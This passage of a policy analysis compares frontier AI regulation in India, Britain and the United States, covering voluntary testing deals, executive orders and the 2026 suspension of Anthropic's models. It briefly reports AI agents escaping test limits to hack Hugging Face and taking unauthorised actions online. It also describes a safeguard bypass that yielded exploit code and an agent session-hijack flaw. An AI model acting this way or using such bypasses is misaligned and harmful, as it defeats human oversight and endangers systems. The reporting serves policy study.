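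India's dependence on foreign models explains the retreat better. Most of its AI companies build applications on models from abroad, and a startup founder told Mohanty and Sahu that this was the country's competitive advantage. A permission rule would have given American developers a reason to launch in India late or not at all. In June 2026 Krishnan was in Washington seeking assurances that India would not suddenly lose access to models such as Claude, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). A government seeking such assurances has to be careful about setting its own conditions for access.

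Industrial policy explains who got exemptions. As Chandrasekhar excused startups from the permission rule, the government was pressing Google to restore Indian apps it had removed from its store in a dispute over fees. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's annual economic survey, later argued for developing AI for particular sectors rather than pursuing scale for its own sake, because India is short of capital, computing capacity and energy. That strategy gives the government more reason to go easy on applications than on frontier models, since strict rules for frontier models would mostly burden foreign companies. However, the government is also funding Indian models that it may not want to hold back.

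The consultation paper should help distinguish between these explanations. If India has been silent about frontier models mainly because it depends on foreign developers, the paper will probably focus on deepfakes and harm to users, with few demands on developers before release. But the ministry blamed the delay on advances in frontier models, which suggests a more ambitious paper, since those advances would be an odd reason to hold back one that was mainly about deepfakes.

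## United Kingdom: a promised frontier AI law that was not introduced

British ministers accepted in early 2024 that Britain would eventually need a separate law for the most powerful AI models, whereas the Indian government did not say it wanted a separate AI law until 2026. A new British government promised such a law in July 2024, but no bill had reached Parliament by December 2026. Meanwhile, Britain built AISI, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The British case therefore shows how much safety work a government can get developers to do voluntarily, and how easily they can stop doing it.

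### Waiting, with conditions attached

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, or formal statement of policy, called *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, with no new AI law or AI regulator. This suited AI in banking or medicine, but no regulator's field covered the training of a general-purpose model.

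The government relied on expertise and persuasion for frontier models. It put £100 million into a taskforce, and in November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and several did, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At the summit, developers agreed that governments could test new models before release, and the taskforce became AISI. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. This was Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting, and his government was at least funding some of the research that would make waiting worthwhile.

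The government went further in its February 2024 reply to comments on the white paper, saying that all countries would ultimately have to legislate once they understood the risks better. It also described when it would consider binding measures, for example if it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary ones. No other British government has come as close to publishing what a regulatory threat needs, a test that developers could pass to avoid a law.

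A reason to apply the test soon appeared when Politico reported that AISI had been unable to examine some models before release, despite the Bletchley agreement. Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned. According to Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that withheld a model, and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. But Sunak had just called a general election, so developers never found out whether his government would carry out its threat.

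### The bill that kept slipping

Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out plans for the parliamentary session, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The list of bills published with the speech did not include an AI bill, so the promise had neither a draft text nor a date.

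*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had first planned a short bill requiring developers to hand over their models for AISI to test, and had hoped to publish it within months of taking office. They had since delayed it until at least the summer, partly to align with the new Trump administration. That month, Britain also joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of about a year. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill.

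The two delays had different causes. Ministers waited for Washington to keep their options open, which fits the definition of deliberate vagueness. Widening the bill to cover copyright looks more like a political mistake. A short testing bill would have affected a handful of companies, whereas copyright was the subject of one of the fiercest parliamentary fights of 2025, in which the House of Lords repeatedly tried to make developers disclose which works they had trained on. Once ministers had tied the two subjects together, a copyright dispute could delay the testing rule for dangerous models. Ministers might have widened the bill to bury the testing duty, but pressure from musicians and writers gave them another obvious reason to do it.

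Ministers also do not appear to have been withholding a finished bill. A Labour source told *The Guardian* in February 2025 that there were still no hard proposals for what the law would contain. This counts against the idea that they carefully planned to keep developers uncertain.

### "Under consideration"

Andy Burnham's government inherited the promise in a year when AI incidents made it harder to ignore. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Liam Byrne's committee asked about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026), the AI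 minister, replied on 23 September that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This reply kept the government's options open but told developers very little about what to expect.

About a week later, Narayan told the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He cited copyright law and argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it.

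Even if he had been right about copyright law, this would not have addressed the main worry of the people asking for a frontier law, which is models that American and Chinese companies train abroad and then sell or release in Britain. Copyright law is hard to apply to those models. According to Breese, when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

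Narayan had some reason to expect people to believe his promise on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech, he pointed out that he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images without consent and announced a social media ban for under-16s. British ministers, then, like their Indian counterparts, act fairly quickly against harms that voters can already see, but they have been much less ready to act against models whose worst effects are still predictions.

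The government has a coherent argument for this order of events. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that ministers had first built up public-sector capability, above all at AISI, so that they could regulate quickly where things went wrong. The witness also doubted that "static forms of regulation" suited AI. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument for building expertise first, but Britain has not adopted the reporting duties they propose, through which ministers would learn that something had gone wrong.

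On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds went further and rejected a testing duty, arguing that it would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Days before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. The two positions are compatible, since a norm can be voluntary, but a developer listening to both would have learned that the British state wants the testing and doesn't intend to require it.

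### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reached a different conclusion three weeks earlier. It had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence in October. One of its questions, listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework. They fall into four groups:

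| Subject | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Standards | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk |
| Information | Legal powers to get access to models; independent verification of safety claims; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Before release | Evidence that a model is safe; controls on training, containment and developers' own use of unreleased models |
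| At release and afterwards | Powers to restrict or halt a model; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; liability and redress |

The information gaps are the easiest to justify filling now, because filling them requires process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommended. Defining acceptable harm is harder. People still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (2026).

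The lack of thresholds also weakens any threat the government is making, because developers don't know what would satisfy the government. Ministers could publish provisional thresholds now without a vote in Parliament, so they can't blame the legislative timetable for this particular vagueness.

The power to halt a model matters most when AISI and a developer disagree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action then, and the developer's view currently prevails. A British power to stop a release would still do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers are producing more and more of these, and no regulator can recall the copies. The committee accepts that no single measure would be enough and proposes combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm,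 digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This may be the request most relevant to uncertainty, because a company currently has to work out for itself which of several regulators and bills might apply. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also complained that developers are too free to pass liability on to the companies that use their models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, burdens that fall only on those companies are the ones that can lead a developer to cut its own safety work.

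### What AISI got by asking

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so its access depends on what developers are willing to give. The record, as far as it is public, is uneven:

| Date | Models | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Several developers' models | Some withheld before release |
| November and December 2024 | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Tested before release, jointly with the US institute |
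| By May 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | Contact with Anthropic before deployment |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested with the developers' safety classifiers switched off |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld |
| October 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Access before release promised again |

A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged" is weaker than "tested" and could mean anything from a phone call to weeks of experiments. Still, the reported engagement was a clear improvement on early 2024.

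The terms can also be generous. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes hacking tests that AISI began on 25 July. AISI gave the models internet access and disabled the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so it could see what the models would do without them. Ordinary customers can't disable these classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet, and AISI thought its own test design had contributed. It then published the results, although they embarrassed Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI itself.

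Publishing findings does not give AISI control over releases, however. None of the accounts of its work describes a developer cancelling a release because of what it found. Developers may well have fixed problems quietly, and AISI has reason not to take credit because it depends on their goodwill. Unless developers have to disclose such fixes, outsiders can't tell whether a test led to any improvement in the model.

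Parliament has had even less success by asking for information. Byrne requested the full version of a report by METR, an independent evaluator that had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing passages could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's concern was reasonable, since a leak could intensify the race. But it was a reason not to publish the passages, and Byrne was now asking only for a confidential copy.

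### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds mainly argued that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took "a legal step". In his view, a country that writes AI rules but has no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with plenty of companies and no rules. He conflated AISI's access to some models before they go on sale with British customers' ability to buy them afterwards. A law could affect one without affecting the other.

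AISI has already lost early access to a model once, and British law was not the cause. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented this as Anthropic's own decision. A fuller explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first and explained, "Because they're American companies".

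In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. It based this on the American restrictions on Anthropic's models that had also worried India, and on later limits on OpenAI's. So Britain lost access at least twice in a year while doing what Reynolds recommends. These episodes can't show what would happen under a law, but they do show that going without one doesn't reliably protect customers' access.

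Narayan won back AISI's access in October by negotiating with Washington. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

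According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The argument works well where access to British customers is concerned. Suppose a developer makes £600 million a year in Britain and a new model would add a tenth to that, or £5 million a month. If a compulsory test costs £2 million and delays the British launch by a month, the developer loses £7 million per model. Ten models a year would cost it £70 million, far less than the £600 million it would lose by leaving, so it would complain but stay.

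The realistic drawback is delay, because developers release new models every few weeks and a month-long test could leave British customers permanently one model behind. That would matter a lot to a bank trying to fix its software before attackers with the newest model find the holes. A law could avoid much of this delay by letting AISI start its tests before launch and setting a deadline for the result.

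Byrne's argument is weaker on early access. Britain can use its control over sales to make a developer submit a model before selling it there, but not before releasing it in the United States, let alone before using it internally. The requirement also has a time-inconsistency problem, because ministers would be tempted to exempt an untested model that British customers badly wanted.

Reynolds's case would be stronger if he focused less on the companies and more on Washington. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. An administration willing to do that might well cut off AISI in response to a British testing law. The risk is serious, but it depends on how a law is written and negotiated. Washington would find it much harder to call a law an attack on American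 companies if it copied a reporting duty already in force in California than if it required companies to get a licence to sell.

Officials' fear that a new regulator would damage AISI's relationships with developers also has some basis. A developer may hide problems from a regulator that it would share with scientists who can't punish it. Britain handles this problem in aviation by having one body investigate accidents to learn from them and a separate one regulate airlines. Parliament could likewise leave AISI as it is and give another body the power to demand evidence or stop a release. Developers might still assume that AISI would pass its findings to the regulator, so the law would need to limit what AISI could share.

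Anthropic has publicly asked for AI laws, which makes a threat to leave Britain over a modest one less plausible in its case. White's letter to Byrne cited an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI safety legislation.

### What companies said when they invested

There is little evidence that Britain's indecision attracted or repelled investment. The clearest case of a large company mentioning regulation is Microsoft, which announced $30 billion of investment in Britain in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Its president, Brad Smith, said that such an investment would have been inconceivable a few years earlier because of the regulatory climate and the lack of demand. He probably meant competition policy, since Britain's competition regulator had initially blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023.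 Ministers had delayed the AI bill twice by the time of the announcement, which may have encouraged Microsoft to invest or had no effect on its decision.

The Dataiku poll of chief executives adds little here because it mostly covered companies that use AI. For companies that build data centres, electricity and planning permission are likely to matter more than a testing duty, which would apply to their models wherever the data centres were. Public money also makes the UK case harder to interpret, as it does for India. eWeek reports that the government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, covering chips, computing and skills.

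The committee argued the opposite, that safety rules would help growth because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy. That figure is what AI might be worth if Britain adopts it, and doesn't show how much adoption depends on a law. The committee's suggestion that Britain could export AI testing and assurance is more concrete, because a compulsory test would give British testing firms their first customers.

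### Why developers still cooperate

AISI struggled to get access to models in early 2024, just after the government had described when it might legislate. It had much better access in May 2026, when the King's Speech contained no AI bill. This suggests that developers were not cooperating mainly to avoid a British law. If they had been, their cooperation should have faded as a law became less likely. The comparison is imperfect because the institute was only a few months old in 2024 and models have become more dangerous since.

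AISI's expertise explains the pattern better. Its specialists test models for hacking and other dangerous abilities, and developers would struggle to buy such demanding tests elsewhere. A good result also reassures governments and large customers. This cooperation doesn't depend on ministers being vague, and would probably survive a clear statement that no law was coming. But it lasts only as long as the developer finds the tests useful, and it gives AISI little leverage over a company that expects a bad result.

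Pressure from Washington explains the interruption. The White House made a non-binding request, and Anthropic seems to have complied quickly. The request had force because the same government had already blocked the company's foreign releases that year. This is how informal threats should work under the reputation model, but Britain has no comparable record with frontier developers. When Britain wanted its access back, Narayan's most useful step was to lobby the American government.

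Developers are also well placed to judge how serious British ministers are. In her letter, Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She was concerned about the conflict of interest, but such hires also make it harder for ministers to keep developers uncertain about their intentions.

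The promise may still have some effect. Only one parliamentary session has ended since Labour made it, because the session that began in July 2024 was unusually long, and the change of prime minister gave developers some reason to reassess how likely a law was. Reynolds's interview will have lowered their estimates again. The more credible threat is now the testing power in the proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. When an MP asked about AI vulnerabilities in May, the government said only that it would keep that bill "under review", but by October it was seeking the testing power. A developer that stopped watching for a British AI bill after the third delay could therefore still face a compulsory test.

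## United States: voluntary frameworks, revoked orders and sudden directives

The US government has far more power over frontier developers than Britain or India does, because most of the leading ones are American. Since 2023 it has asked them for promises, ordered them to report on their models, cancelled that order and, in June 2026, forced one of them to switch off its two newest models. Congress set no federal standard for frontier AI in those years, so developers learned what the government wanted mainly from presidents and their officials, who can change policy very quickly.

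### Promises made while Congress discussed licences

In 2023 senators were debating whether companies should need a licence to build the most powerful models, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported at a hearing in May. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made similar promises in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

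The promises had no deadlines or penalties. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues, which suggests they meant them more as a stopgap than as a way to avoid a law. Talk of licences may still have encouraged them to sign, since a developer that expects a licensing bill has reason to look responsible. But some of the companies were asking for regulation at the time, and the White House was also offering good publicity, so the timing doesn't show which motive led them to sign.

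### Fifteen months of compulsory reporting

President Biden made part of this mandatory on 30 October 2023. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.

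This was a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend. It specified who had to report and what, and it did not limit what anyone could build. Its weakness was that a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A further order that week told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

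Developers could have anticipated that the order might be revoked and planned for it. Suppose two developers understood what the order required but disagreed about how likely it was to be repealed. A reporting system would cost each of them $10 million to set up and save $4 million a year in legal and staff costs while the duty lasted, so it would pay for itself in two and a half years. In October 2023 the next presidential term was about 15 months away. A developer that put the chance of repeal at 50 per cent would have expected the duty to last a little over three years and built the system. One that put it at 80 per cent would have expected about two years and used spreadsheets instead.

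### Overriding state laws without replacing them

For the rest of 2025 the administration was fairly clear that it wanted less regulation. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the administration's approach in that period as generally "hands-off", and the July 2025 AI Action Plan was mostly about building data centres, speeding up innovation and staying ahead of China. The uncertainty was over the states, because California and New York were writing laws for frontier developers and Republicans in Congress wanted to stop them.

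In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump tried to get a similar result through a December executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so companies still had to obey state laws that the president opposed. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

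In March 2026 the White House published a framework of recommendations to Congress for a single national approach to AI. It was not binding, but companies could infer from it what legislation the president would probably sign.

The most ambitious attempt at a bill came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law. The next president could not then have ended them by executive order.

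House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower bill followed in July. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but there was still no federal standard in December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard is now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

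This is deadlock rather than deliberate vagueness, since most of the politicians involved have said plainly what they want but disagree with each other. The sensible response for a developer is to comply with the strictest state law while lobbying Congress to override it.

### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

Federal policy on the models themselves began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic voluntarily limited access to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. On 4 May, journalists reported that the White House was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, an idea close to the licensing senators had discussed three years earlier.

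Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had phoned him beforehand. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

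Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The government would get a model up to 30 days early instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the commerce secretary gained a role. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said Sacks had obtained the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

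The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model before its release, and help pick the trusted partners who would get it next.

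Thirty days was a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the period ends at the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Officials therefore get an earlier look than the press coverage suggested.

Section 3 ended with the assurance Sacks had wanted, that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, thought this reinforced the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach. WilmerHale warned clients that the voluntary terms might gradually become conditions for government contracts. Both readings were reasonable, but neither prepared developers for what happened ten days later.

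The assurance limited only what officials could do under that section. Under Section 5, agencies kept every power they already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, and nobody could enforce the order in court.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was for vetted partners working on cyber defence. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both, including its own foreign employees.

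The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their products faced a similar problem. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could extend to software that automatically sends an employee's request to a restricted model.

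Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. It later learned that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

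Anthropic repeated the test on eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published the directive or its own evidence, so officials may have known of something worse. But if Anthropic is right, other developers could not learn from the case what to avoid. A rule against models that can do what Fable did would have covered most of the market, but nobody applied such a rule to the other models.

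Anthropic had also done what the new order asked. Before the launch, it had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic still received the directive. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm takes voluntary measures because the government accepts them in place of a rule. Here the government had made no such promise, so a developer could reasonably conclude that early testing earned it goodwill but would not protect it from a directive.

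The government has a case for intervening quickly, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and an official who suspects that such a model is helping attackers can't spend two months on a consultation. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. But while an emergency can justify acting on a Friday evening, it doesn't explain why the letter left out the specific reasons, or why the remedy concerned nationality when the complaint was about a safeguard.

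### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the model was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of the terms. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It made four commitments to the government:

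- early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them;
- quick warnings about serious ways round the safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. That wording could describe almost anything, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about foreigners. Foreigners regained access to Fable on the same day as Americans.

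The directive probably did little for safety directly. The new classifier blocks something that weaker models could already do, and it interrupts harmless programming work more often. Companies using Mythos to repair their software had to do without it for at least two weeks, and nobody could use Fable for 18 days. The four commitments are worth more, if Anthropic keeps them, because they give government testers more time and help. But some of them describe work the company was already doing, and it had doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before the launch. That was before the directive but after talk of pre-clearance had begun, so fear of regulation may have played some part.

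### Was OpenAI asked or told?

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else had to wait until 9 July.

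A limited release does not by itself show pressure, since Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos in April. But OpenAI made clear that it did not prefer to release models this way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5.6 below the level of hacking ability that its frontier safety policy calls critical, and OpenAI told DW that government control of access should not become the "long-term default". It still complied, less than two weeks after its main rival lost two models. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

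Officials disagreed about what they had done. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. A week later, a White House official rejected the idea that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." Developers can't rely on both statements for the next release, because they would launch when ready if they believed the official but wait for a call from the Commerce Department if they believed Lutnick. The technology analysis firm Constellation Research thought the episode's main lesson was the lack of any set process (*Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

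The June events are some of the best evidence that a government can change a frontier developer's conduct without a new law. British ministers talked about legislating for years, and developers could wait to see what happened. Washington instead used an existing power against a named company, then made a request to OpenAI. Seeing that power used changed behaviour, and the vagueness about criteria may have added to the effect, because OpenAI could not have been sure that anything short of full compliance was safe.

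### A framework that outsiders could not read

The order's 60 days ended at the start of August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for testing models, but had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and sent edits. A White House official said the government was talking to many more companies.

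Smaller developers complained almost immediately, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Developers of open-source models had mostly been left out too, and Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this helped the big companies. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, objected to the administration's "unpredictable approach". In September, a coalition from both left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

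It is reasonable to keep part of such a document secret, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers or help a developer train its model to pass. The government could hide the test questions and still publish who decides, how long a review takes, what happens to a model that fails and how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants similar rules whenever the government restricts a model, including compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

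Secrecy here also provides little of the restraint that defenders of ambiguity expect from it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity restrains an opponent who can't see what the other side has. But the three developers most in need of restraint had read the framework and helped edit it. Their smaller competitors, their customers and Congress had to guess what it said.

This federal episode comes closest to deliberate vagueness, because the government had a finished text and chose not to release it. The June directive looks more like improvisation by officials who had received an alarming report and had no procedure for dealing with it.

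By December the White House also had a nonbinding accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the two sides agreed deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The first is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are similar in substance to the promises of July 2023, and again no law enforces them, but the deadlines make them much easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask the six companies to name their auditors.

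### What CAISI's agreements delivered

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has always relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. It signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements had by then been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation lists the May agreements under "testing requirement" in its entry *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*, though no company had to sign one.

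The agreements survived a change of president, a new name and the repeal of Biden's order, a better record than that of the compulsory reporting duty. Companies had their own reasons to continue, because government testers have expertise and classified knowledge that a private firm can't buy.

They have also led to at least one documented fix. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take over the user's session, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. There are few other public examples of a test that made a developer change a product.

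Two more cases followed in the summer of 2026, under greater pressure. CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. It then tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. CAISI didn't publish its findings in either case, so outsiders can't tell whether either model became safer or whether the tests mainly reassured the White House.

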